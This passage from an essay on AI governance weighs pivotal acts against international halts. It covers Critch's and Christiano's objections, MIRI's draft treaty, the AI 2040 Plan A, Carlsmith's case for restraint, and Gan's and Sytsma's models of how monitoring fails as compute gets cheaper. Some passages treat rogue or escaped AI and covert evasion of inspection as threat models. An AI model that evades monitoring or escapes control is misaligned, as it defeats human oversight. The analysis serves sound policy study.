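Both stories undermine the assumption in MIRI's plan that ending the acute risk period would allow people to think without pressure, though neither shows that a winning group would rush. Cederborg says this about the first, and the details make any one such story unlikely. But MIRI itself expected hurried, irreversible decisions about the long-term future to turn out catastrophically badly. A pivotal act would therefore have to come with institutions that keep the winners from rushing, and the ability to disable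 everyone else's AI does not provide them.

### Critch's objections and the shared alternative

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects are allowed to continue after the first safe AGI is built, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he denies that the first group should therefore use its AGI to shut the others down by force, whether by hacking, sabotage, propaganda or threats.

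Critch thinks a pivotal act would do some of its harm long before anyone carried it out. A laboratory planning one would have to recruit people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents, and other organisations would avoid working with it. As the laboratory grew, its members would begin to suspect one another of disloyalty, and if they obtained a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Critch (2022) adds in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that a chief executive would have reason to fear such employees, because someone willing to attack other companies for the greater good might take the AGI and use it against their own company.

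Rival laboratories would react too, fearing for their control over the future and even for their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware could hurt people. They would probably race harder and take less care, so the attempt to escape a dangerous competition would make it worse. This would begin as soon as rivals suspected the plan. Secrecy might delay their suspicion, but Critch points out that employees leave and talk.

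Critch thinks the argument for acting alone overlooks a laboratory's ability to persuade outsiders with evidence. Before it has AGI, a laboratory will probably develop other surprising AI capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential people who doubted they were possible. Those people can then help bring in regulation. Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy the hardware of an AI that has escaped control, but he objects to AI companies being the ones who plan to do it.

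Critch calls his alternative a pivotal process, in which many institutions together bring about the change that a single pivotal act would. His example is an "AI immune system", which combines a much more secure internet with a network of devices that can use electromagnetic pulses to destroy the electronics in any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Different companies and states would design and build the devices and install them in their own territory. Critch admits that this would take a lot of coordination and may not succeed, but he considers it safer because the world would change piece by piece and with the consent of more people.

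Yudkowsky replied that the plan to develop hardware-destroying devices for emergencies sounded "obviously impossible in real life". He challenged Critch to start with a ban on gain-of-function research, which gives viruses or other organisms new abilities, such as spreading more easily. He said such a ban should be vastly simpler, and that he would change how he spoke of pivotal acts if people could achieve the harder goal.

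The challenge is a fair test of how well governments cooperate when a danger is known but has not yet caused an undisputed disaster. Far less money depends on gain-of-function research than on AI, so an AI agreement should be harder to reach. But Critch expects cooperation to follow demonstrations that alarm powerful people, and a failure to ban something before such a shock is weak evidence of what governments would do after one.

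Yudkowsky also criticized the immune system itself. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He thought the plan sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because Critch left those details vague. This is a strong reply to the claim that a process would avoid coercion, since a country that refused monitoring could shelter the AI that the system is meant to stop. But Critch's point about trust largely stands, because rivals have less reason to panic about force that many governments have publicly agreed on than about force that one company is planning in private.

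Defenders of pivotal acts also distinguish between a group being less likely to cause a disaster and the world being less likely to suffer one. A cautious group is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but one may still follow if its caution leaves AI development to others. One defender worried that Critch's approach would make people ashamed to discuss pivotal acts, even though there might be, say, a 10 per cent chance that humanity needs one.

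In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejects the idea that a single act has to settle the matter. He shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism about governments and expects that an agreement not to build powerful AI would be hard to reach, but he thinks aligned AI could lower the risk in many smaller ways, such as speeding up alignment research or convincingly demonstrating the danger. In reply to a similar objection elsewhere, a defender of pivotal acts said that AGI is too new for past patterns of gradual improvement to be much of a guide.

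Christiano also points out that an AI powerful enough to take away everyone's GPUs could impose any other policy on the world. States would correctly see it as a threat to their existence and respond forcefully. He thinks ordinary political work is more likely to restrict powerful computers than a laboratory is to build such an AI without destroying the world. A company that seizes this much power to enforce one limited rule also has to be trusted to stop there, because nobody outside it could force it to.

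One reader of Critch's essay suggested treating the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone with an unlimited, perfectly aligned AI would need no political support, and someone who already ruled the world would need no AI. Neither case is realistic, so any workable plan needs some of both abilities. Each government that agrees to a rule leaves fewer actors that an AI would have to stop by force.

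### MIRI's turn to an international halt

MIRI eventually moved a long way towards the political end of that trade-off. According to MIRI's history, its leaders had become pessimistic about their technical research by 2020. In 2023, after ChatGPT's success, they shifted much of their effort to informing the public. In early 2024, MIRI said it now wanted the world's major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

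The obstacles to such an agreement had seemed so obvious that MIRI had previously put more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI. It changed its mind partly because it had lost confidence that anyone would solve alignment in time. It had also found politicians and the public more willing to listen than it expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, for example, the majority leader began by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

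In 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that a pivotal act must require superintelligence, because as far as he could tell nothing people could do without it would be enough. People could, however, carry out a worldwide halt without superintelligence. MIRI did not adopt its new strategy because it had become more hopeful about AI. Its ranking of the options is now close to Christiano's, although its leaders are far more pessimistic about the overall odds.

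The goal of ending the acute risk period remained after the change. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who was then also one of MIRI's leaders, suggested using the delay to make people more intelligent, perhaps by uploading them, so that they could solve alignment later. This would be the second stage that the delay needs to be pivotal. MIRI said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. It wanted governments that were not yet ready to halt AI to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects if they later decided to.

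In May 2026, MIRI repeated that if anyone anywhere builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely result is catastrophe (MIRI, 2026). MIRI now calls for all AI development to stop until researchers have solved alignment, and its staff have drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, presents the draft in full. A halt avoids giving one group an overwhelmingly powerful AI, but it brings back the weakest-link problem that the pivotal act was meant to escape. By the reasoning in Yudkowsky's point 4, a halt will only delay the danger unless it also stops progress in chips and algorithms.

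## International halts with limits that tighten over time

A halt that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model gets weaker every year that algorithms improve. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation by a chip. Suppose that better algorithms and data divide the number of operations needed for a given ability by g each year. After t years, a training run of C operations then achieves what C × g^t operations achieve today. If g is 3, a run at one ninth of the limit achieves after two years what a run at the full limit achieves now. To keep the best legal model from improving, the limit L has to fall at the same rate:

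L(t) = L(0) / g^t

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article for Time magazine, Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause, but he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years. Under his proposal, governments would track every GPU sold, cap the compute for training, and lower the cap over the years to offset more efficient algorithms. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large GPU cluster, governments in the agreement should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

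A falling cap partly answers his own objection that restraint only delays the danger, but it applies to smaller and smaller computers over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the cap has to fall by a factor of about 59,000 in a decade to offset the gains.

### What the MIRI draft would limit

The draft agreement that Scher and other MIRI researchers published in November 2025 turns this idea into legal clauses. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next country would probably take a couple of years if China stopped too. They expect other countries to join for security and access to AI chips, and suggest sanctions against those that don't join. Each government would have to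 enforce the rules on everyone in its territory.

The draft measures computing capacity in units of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
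| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical uses |
| Further training of older models with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100s or equivalent chips | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

Scher and colleagues start the ban on training below the frontier, partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. The agreement could not recall weights that developers had already published, but its limit on further training would stop anyone from legally making large changes to those models.

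The limits on chips and training support each other. By the paper's calculation, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a small, unregistered cluster could break the ban only very slowly. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same cluster could match a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today in 81 days, and after four years it could do so in nine days. To give the same protection after two years, the chip limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to fewer than two.

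### Checking chips and checking researchers

Each country would have 120 days to find its large clusters and bring them into monitored facilities. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 10,000 H100s are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Because the limit has to fall over time, each reduction would cover computers that are harder to find.

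New chips are easier to track because a few companies dominate each stage of production. Inspectors could follow the chips from the factory to the data centre, where cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would help them tell whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. If inspectors could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

Countries could also request inspections of suspicious sites, and the host would have 24 hours to grant access. Each inspection would need the consent of every member of an Executive Council, which would at first consist of only the United States and China. As written, either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly compensates for this by encouraging both to use their own intelligence services and by requiring members to offer asylum to whistleblowers.

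The draft also restricts research, because limits on chips alone cannot make up for falling costs. It would ban work on much better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on narrow uses, such as diagnosing disease, could continue. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they fear that without them ordinary home computers would become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

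A falling cap can offset steady progress if inspectors notice that progress in time, but sudden progress is harder to offset. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different way of building AI might need far fewer chips from the start. The research ban is meant to prevent such discoveries, whereas a cap can be lowered in response only after somebody has made them.

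To enforce that ban, governments would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But they estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and that millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. They acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue an alternative approach. The ban would probably work much better against large teams that build on today's methods than against a small group with a new idea.

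### Countries that stay outside

Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, although they could still rent monitored chips in member countries. Given credible evidence that any state or group was trying to build superintelligence, a member could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, it would have to try measures such as sanctions first. It would also have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not annex territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

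These powers follow from the weakest-link problem. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has probably kept down the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons anyway. A treaty that limits nuclear weapons can still do a lot of good despite four exceptions, but Scher and colleagues think a halt on superintelligence would fail if even one country built it.

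Readers of Yudkowsky's article disagreed about whether such threats would be safer than the danger they address. One pointed out that Israel destroyed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. A third thought the policy made sense for someone who puts the chance of doom without it above 99 per cent, as Yudkowsky does, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who puts it below 20 per cent. Nuclear-armed countries that refuse to join are also the hardest case for the MIRI draft, which therefore depends heavily on nuclear powers joining willingly.

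### How the limits change and how the halt could end

A technical body would test models trained between the two limits to see what a given amount of compute could now achieve. If the results were worrying, its director could lower the limits immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it.

The limits therefore would not fall automatically. Scher and colleagues present the consensus requirement as protection against pressure to weaken the rules, but it also makes the rules harder to strengthen. If algorithms keep improving, a government that wants more powerful AI only has to veto every reduction and wait. A schedule that lowered the limits every year unless both countries agreed to stop would put the burden of getting agreement on the side that wanted looser limits. The draft also provides for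 a review conference every three years. If algorithms improved threefold each year, they would improve by a factor of 27 between conferences.

The agreement has no expiry date, but it is not meant to be permanent. Possible conditions for lifting it include an alignment field that has solved problems successfully for years, broad agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a careful AI project under worldwide monitoring. Meeting the alignment conditions could amount to a one-time fix, but the controls on proliferation would have to continue, and everyone outside the approved project would still be under a ban.

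A country could leave with 12 months' notice. It would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking machines, and it could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. A great power seems unlikely to accept those terms when leaving. Scher and colleagues note that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also had no expiry date, and that the United States left it in 2019.

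Scher and colleagues also warn that technical progress could defeat their plan. When they wrote, they thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it, but new AI abilities or new ways of building AI could make it less effective. Once a model can cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, controlling training is no longer enough. Inspectors must also control what people do with existing models, which is more intrusive and may not be possible. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously have such abilities. The longer governments wait, the more chips and capable models they would have to bring under control, and Scher and colleagues say the political will does not yet exist.

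### Two plans that allow more AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, argues for a different kind of limit in the book-length essay *Keep the Future Human*. As Carlsmith describes the proposal, people would give up AI that combines generality, autonomy and high capability, and build "tool AI" instead. A narrow medical system could be very capable and still be allowed. Chips could help enforce the limit by reporting their location, connecting only to approved chips or running below a set speed.

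Aguirre's reason for wanting an agreement is close to the argument for a pivotal act. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* lists four ways a race can end: the racers stop, by agreement or under outside force; one wins and stops the rest; they destroy one another's ability to continue; or several build superintelligence at about the same time. But a government that saw a rival about to win would have strong reason to attack first. Aguirre concludes that no existing institution could safely house a superintelligence project, so the only good ending is for everyone to stop.

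That requires national governments to restrain companies, and unprecedented cooperation to restrain governments. The limit on AGI is also more open-ended than a pause, since tool AI is supposed to supply many of the benefits people want from AGI. Carlsmith hopes tool AI could supply some of them but expects worse trade-offs than Aguirre does. He regards tool AI as a stage on the way to something else, because permanent restraint would be hard to sustain and would deprive the world of the main benefits of superintelligence.

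*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, proposes a temporary halt to AI progress. The non-profit group, which earlier published the scenario *AI 2027*, calls the proposal "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the plan, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, hold AI at roughly the level of top human experts, pause further progress in 2035, and resume in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Even under the plan, only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

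Plan A differs most from MIRI's draft in its treatment of research. Companies could study new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that unused chips and forbidden techniques would pile up like dry wood. A country that broke the agreement could use them all at once and improve its AI much faster than it could have without the pause. The danger would also spread as more companies and countries acquired the necessary chips and software during the 2030s.

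How much this matters depends on how high the risk would be without the plan. If a rapid takeoff would probably kill everyone anyway, making it faster adds little risk. But if the risk without the plan is only 10 per cent, as in one of Forethought's examples, the stockpile could make things much worse.

The plan is meant to make cheating self-defeating. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and China's would be in Canada. The American chips would stop working without regular encrypted permission from China. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats these host countries as convenient locations rather than governments with interests of their own. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union would also have leverage and would bargain over the terms. He doubts that making data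 centres easy to destroy would necessarily make the situation stable.

Secret projects are a further problem. A defence of the plan in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that an illegal project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the agreement, and would be hard to hide. But its developers could read every new algorithm that the legal laboratories published. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. If that rate continued, better algorithms would make up for a thirtyfold shortage in a little over three years. Plan A therefore relies on detecting such a project or on much slower progress in algorithms.

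Plan A is designed to be temporary and rejects a complete and permanent pause. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the agreement has no procedures for making decisions. If that is right, the plan has a date for restarting but no settled way to decide whether a restart is safe. Even after a successful restart, later developers would still need to be brought to use the safety methods discovered during the pause.

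### Carlsmith's case for restraint, with reservations

Carlsmith starts from the possibility that alignment research needs more time than a race allows. Anyone who accepts this possibility but rejects all restraint has, in effect, no plan for surviving that outcome. Carlsmith also disputes the common view that rivals must always race because each gains by breaking an agreement.

In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence. Each thinks the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if it gets there first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. Suppose a country values a future it leads at 1, a future its rival leads at v, extinction at 0, and a shared future after a slowdown at the midpoint between 1 and v. If the rival races, racing is worth 0.5 and holding back at most 0.4, so the country should race. If the rival holds back, racing is still worth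 0.5, but holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, so holding back is better whenever v is above about 0.11.

So unless a country thinks a future under its rival is almost worthless, it wants to hold back as long as its rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which trust can sustain cooperation but cooperation can collapse if either side assumes the other will cheat. Carlsmith adds that this logic fails for an actor who does not believe in the risk, because that actor will race whatever the others do. Two governments might reassure each other, but as AI capability gets cheaper and more actors acquire it, the chance grows that one of them does not believe in the risk.

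Restraint also does harm, even if everyone obeys. During each year of delay, people die whom a safe superintelligence might have saved, and civilisation faces other dangers. Carlsmith puts the death rate at about 0.75 per cent a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent. On these figures, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. Carlsmith thinks this is easy to achieve for a few years but perhaps not for decades.

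This leads him to a different rule from MIRI's for ending a halt. He would base the decision to resume AI development on how much safer each further year of waiting makes the world. He objects to requiring formal proof or overwhelming scientific agreement first, because waiting carries risks too.

Carlsmith doubts that long halts would work, and one of his main reasons is that algorithms keep improving. If leading developers stop while the compute needed to match them keeps halving every eight months, a rogue actor with a tenth of their compute catches up in just over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly under a halt, since researchers need compute for experiments, but AI that does research could speed up progress again. He thinks a large coalition could prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years by limiting compute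 and tightening the limits over time, but he is much less confident about decades.

A second difficulty comes when a country wants to resume development. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's secrets and keep them from its competitors. No equally neutral body exists between the United States and China. Each would fear that inspectors would pass its algorithms to the other, and perhaps from there to illegal projects. Plan A avoids the need for secrecy by publishing the algorithms, but this creates the stockpile that Forethought worries about. The MIRI draft bans the research instead, but would face the same difficulty if approved development began after the halt.

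Carlsmith concludes that governments should prepare to restrain AI and that even a short delay could help a lot. He disagrees with campaigners who would abandon technical work on alignment and rely on a ban. If halts tend to fail after some years, they are valuable mainly because they give researchers time to find a lasting solution.

### The dangers of a permanent enforcer

Any organization strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project could also fall under a would-be dictator's control, suppress rivals on the pretext of safety, or start a war over a false alarm. Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power, especially if one country enforced it through military dominance or if all advanced AI ended up in a single project. He also worries that democracies might give up a lead that authoritarian states could then take.

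Let h be the yearly chance of catastrophe without enforcement, r the chance that remains with it, and e the chance that the enforcer itself causes a catastrophe. Enforcement helps only if r + e is smaller than h. In the earlier example, fifty unbound actors produced a risk of about 5 per cent a year and five produced 0.5 per cent. Reducing fifty to five would therefore help only if the enforcer added less than 4.5 percentage points. If there had been only five actors at the start, even an enforcer that stopped all of them would have to add less than half a point.

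Even a small yearly risk adds up, so a risk that people might accept for a short halt could be unacceptable in a permanent one.

Defenders reply first that power may become even more concentrated without a halt. Scher and colleagues argue that a private company will probably build superintelligence in that case, and that between one and ten people might control it. This reply is good if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it, but weaker if many groups would have comparable systems. With many such groups, however, the danger from a growing number of actors is greater.

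They also propose to limit what the enforcer does. Inspectors would leave small computers alone, and companies could keep running existing models. Monitoring chips instead of people would also limit the danger. Carlsmith thinks that checking large data centres is much less frightening than searching the world for secret research on algorithms, which would need extraordinary surveillance. But the two kinds of monitoring are hard to keep separate for long. If research continues, smaller computers become dangerous and the chip limit has to extend further into private life. If governments ban the research to prevent this, they have to monitor researchers, as the MIRI draft already proposes.

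As a further safeguard, the United States and China would both have to approve important decisions, so neither could easily turn the agreement against the other. Other countries would have less protection, because the Executive Council could amend the agreement without the consent of other members. The council also acts only by consensus, so it could hardly condemn an unjustified attack by the United States or China. A wider council would be harder for two countries to abuse, but each new member with a veto could also block a necessary tightening of the limits. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and requiring them to be open about what they do.

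He also mentions sunset clauses, under which powers expire unless governments renew them. These would make it harder for an enforcer to keep powers it no longer needed. But if the danger remained and governments failed to agree on a renewal, the limits would end for every actor at once, and by then far more of them might be able to build the dangerous system.

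## How long enforcement can keep up with falling costs

If a government enforces a rule with the same budget every year, the rule gets weaker as the thing it restricts gets cheaper. Two economic models from 2026 address how long enforcement can last in that situation. Tobias Sytsma's model deals with the growing number of actors that enforcers have to watch, while Li Gan's deals with two rival countries and how long each has to react if the other cheats.

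### More buyers, more to enforce

In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) assumes that actors weigh a capability's value to them against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors have reason to acquire it. A regime that wants to keep the capability away from untrustworthy actors will tolerate only limited access, so falling costs widen the gap between the access people want and the access the regime allows. The regime is at risk if enforcing its limit takes more resources than it can sustain.

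As costs fall, controls can weaken even if nobody changes the policy. Export controls and rules about who may rent computing power make a capability more expensive to acquire, which affects only actors who could easily have decided either way. If a control raises the price from $10 million to $20 million, it stops a buyer who values the capability at $15 million but not a government that values it at $1 billion.

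If such a control multiplies the price by k, and the price falls by a factor of r each year, the first buyer and every later one must wait log(k) / log(r) years longer. For the range of training costs given earlier, r is between 2.8 and 14. Doubling the price would then delay buyers by three to eight months, and raising it tenfold would delay them by between ten months and a little over two years.

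A control that adds a fixed burden, such as the risk of a fine or prison, stays effective longer because cheaper AI does not reduce that burden. But it deters buyers only if the authorities can find offenders, and a downloaded model leaves little trace.

Sytsma recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. If that number triples every year and the regime can afford ten times its present spending, the money runs out after 2.1 years when costs grow in proportion to the number of actors, and after 4.2 years when they grow with its square root. Inspecting a few chip factories is closer to the second case than checking on every user is.

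Sytsma says a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them, so failure is not inevitable. He expects export controls and similar tools to buy time but doubts they can contain a capability permanently.

Export controls may not delay a model's spread for long once it is public, because a control that doubles prices has no effect on a free download. Sherman (2026) says in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have historically done far worse than controls on physical goods. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks they can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

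### The response window

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) starts with two countries that have agreed to stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. If the country that is behind secretly resumes capability work, the leader has to find out and restart its own programme before the follower overtakes it. The time the leader has to do this, called the response window, is the follower's catch-up time minus any delay in restarting.

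The follower's progress has two sources:

dB/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(B) + δ(F − B)

F is the leader's capability, B is the follower's, and t is time in months. The first term is the follower's own research, which starts at speed a and grows at rate γ as its computing power increases. The factor φ(B) reflects the help researchers get from better models. The second term is diffusion from the leader, which closes a share δ of the gap each month and stops when the follower catches up.

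Diffusion is fast while there is a lot to copy and slows down as the gap closes. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed a, it would close a gap of G in

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

Gan follows the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, in assuming that the follower is six months behind the leader and would need about twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. For both assumptions to hold, diffusion must supply 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start.

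The catch-up time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, and four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so the speed of research doubles every year. Doubling *a* in the simple formula cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.2. In the full model, the catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after one year of the pause and 5.74 months after two, although the capability gap has not changed.

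Inspections that are fast enough at first can therefore become too slow. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and inspectors take ten months to find out, the follower will already have overtaken the leader.

### What monitoring can cost before the agreement fails

Each country also has to prefer compliance to cheating. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 from cooperation, 1.0 from an open race, and 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival doesn't answer in time. A country that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6.

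Monitoring turns up evidence of a secret advance at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of catching the cheat within a window of w months is then 1 − e^(−mw). If the rival does catch it, both end up in an open race. Cheating does not pay if

2.5 ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 + e^(−mw) × 3.2

or, after rearranging, if m is at least 0.383/w. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring.

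But monitoring costs each country 27m, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more to it than racing. Neither will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The agreement can hold only while

0.383/w ≤ 0.056

which requires a window of at least 6.89 months. The window shrinks to that length at month 18.9. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

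Gan also varies the assumptions, with a planned pause of 36 months:

| Example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | Never starts |

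Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation less risky, so each country has more to lose by cheating. With monitoring at half the cost, the agreement holds almost to the end of the pause. After month 31.8, a country that cheated would no longer have time to catch up before both countries restarted on schedule.

The leader also has to be willing to resume racing. In the scenario behind the example, an open race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the governments believed that figure, the leader would rather fall behind than rejoin the race, so its threat to race would not deter anyone. Safety research during the pause makes racing less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. On these assumptions, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

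The dates are illustrative. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to national survival and control, and the catch-up time and the catastrophe risk are judgements taken from a scenario. The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates, with the window shrinking towards zero if compute keeps growing and nothing else changes. An agreement that also stopped the growth in compute would slow the shrinking, at least until better algorithms made up for the missing compute. Plan A would pause for five years, so it would need much cheaper monitoring than in Gan's main example, or some other way to keep the window open.

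I would put less weight on the assumption that a brief lead is decisive. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced stage first, at month 39.6. Cheating helps the follower only if it can do something important while it is ahead.

Monitoring that is strong enough to deter cheating is also far too weak to reliably prevent it. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters a calculating government catches only 32 per cent of secret advances in time, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent would take about 0.19 findings a month (ln(10)/12), more than three times the rate either country will pay for.

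### From two countries to many actors

Gan's model has two countries, whereas the argument from falling costs is about a growing number of actors. If the same two countries also had to monitor a third, which was equally expensive to watch and paid nothing, their monitoring costs would rise by half. By Gan's formula, the agreement would then last less than six months. If they had to monitor two such countries, the agreement could not start at all.

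Smaller actors usually have less compute, which gives enforcers more time. Gan calculates that, for an agreement to start, a follower with no access to the leader's ideas must be at least 11.6 months behind if it has as much compute as the leader, but only 4.9 months behind if it has a quarter as much. However, the threat that sustains Gan's agreement deters only a rival that fears a race. A criminal group would not care if the United States restarted its AI programme, so enforcers would have to find the group and stop it.

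Sharing information with inspectors also risks exposing secrets, which Gan does not account for. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also be spies. The treaty that the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections. Daley expects AI to make this trade-off harder, because better analysis lets inspectors catch more cheating but also learn more secrets from the same records. If governments take the loss of those secrets into account, Gan's agreement ends sooner.

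### Why the bomb did not spread further

Eight decades after the first nuclear weapons were built, nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). That is far fewer than the first three steps of the argument would suggest, and high costs are only part of the reason.

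Enriching uranium became far cheaper. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes an estimate by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, that in 2014 a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year might have cost as little as $20 million. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. Kemp studied 21 programmes to build centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and told MIT News that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, but many of them, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb.

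Kemp thinks most of these countries had more to lose than to gain from a bomb, because they faced no serious threat and a bomb would have damaged their ties with the United States and other countries that oppose proliferation. International norms also discouraged them. In Sytsma's terms, the cost of a bomb fell, but its value stayed low for most potential buyers.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, give detection more credit. Fissile material is hard to get and large nuclear plants are hard to hide, so for much of the time since the Cold War a country had little chance of building a bomb unnoticed. Detection also improved, though mostly after failures. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, and its discovery led to an agreement that gave them wider powers in countries that accepted it. The discovery of a smuggling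 network run by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan led to better analysis of trade and shipping records.

Kemp is less confident about detection. His 2014 article, *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, describes secret centrifuge programmes as enormously difficult to find. The small number of nuclear states does not show who is right, because inspectors may have deterred many attempts, or few countries may have wanted to try.

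Know-how was a further obstacle, even for countries that had the plans. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* gives the Khan network as an example. Khan stole plans for a centrifuge that its European designers had already abandoned. The plans were incomplete, and nobody explained the choices behind them. Pakistan gave up a simpler design to follow them and took six years to get a working machine. Countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves took two years on average.

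Khan later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Because the customers used the same parts, American and British intelligence could follow shipments from the factory, and in 2003 they intercepted a ship on its way to Libya. Montgomery concludes that the network slowed proliferation overall. North Korea fits that conclusion less well because it learned to make good centrifuges from a Pakistani design, although its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium.

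### Which of these protections AI has

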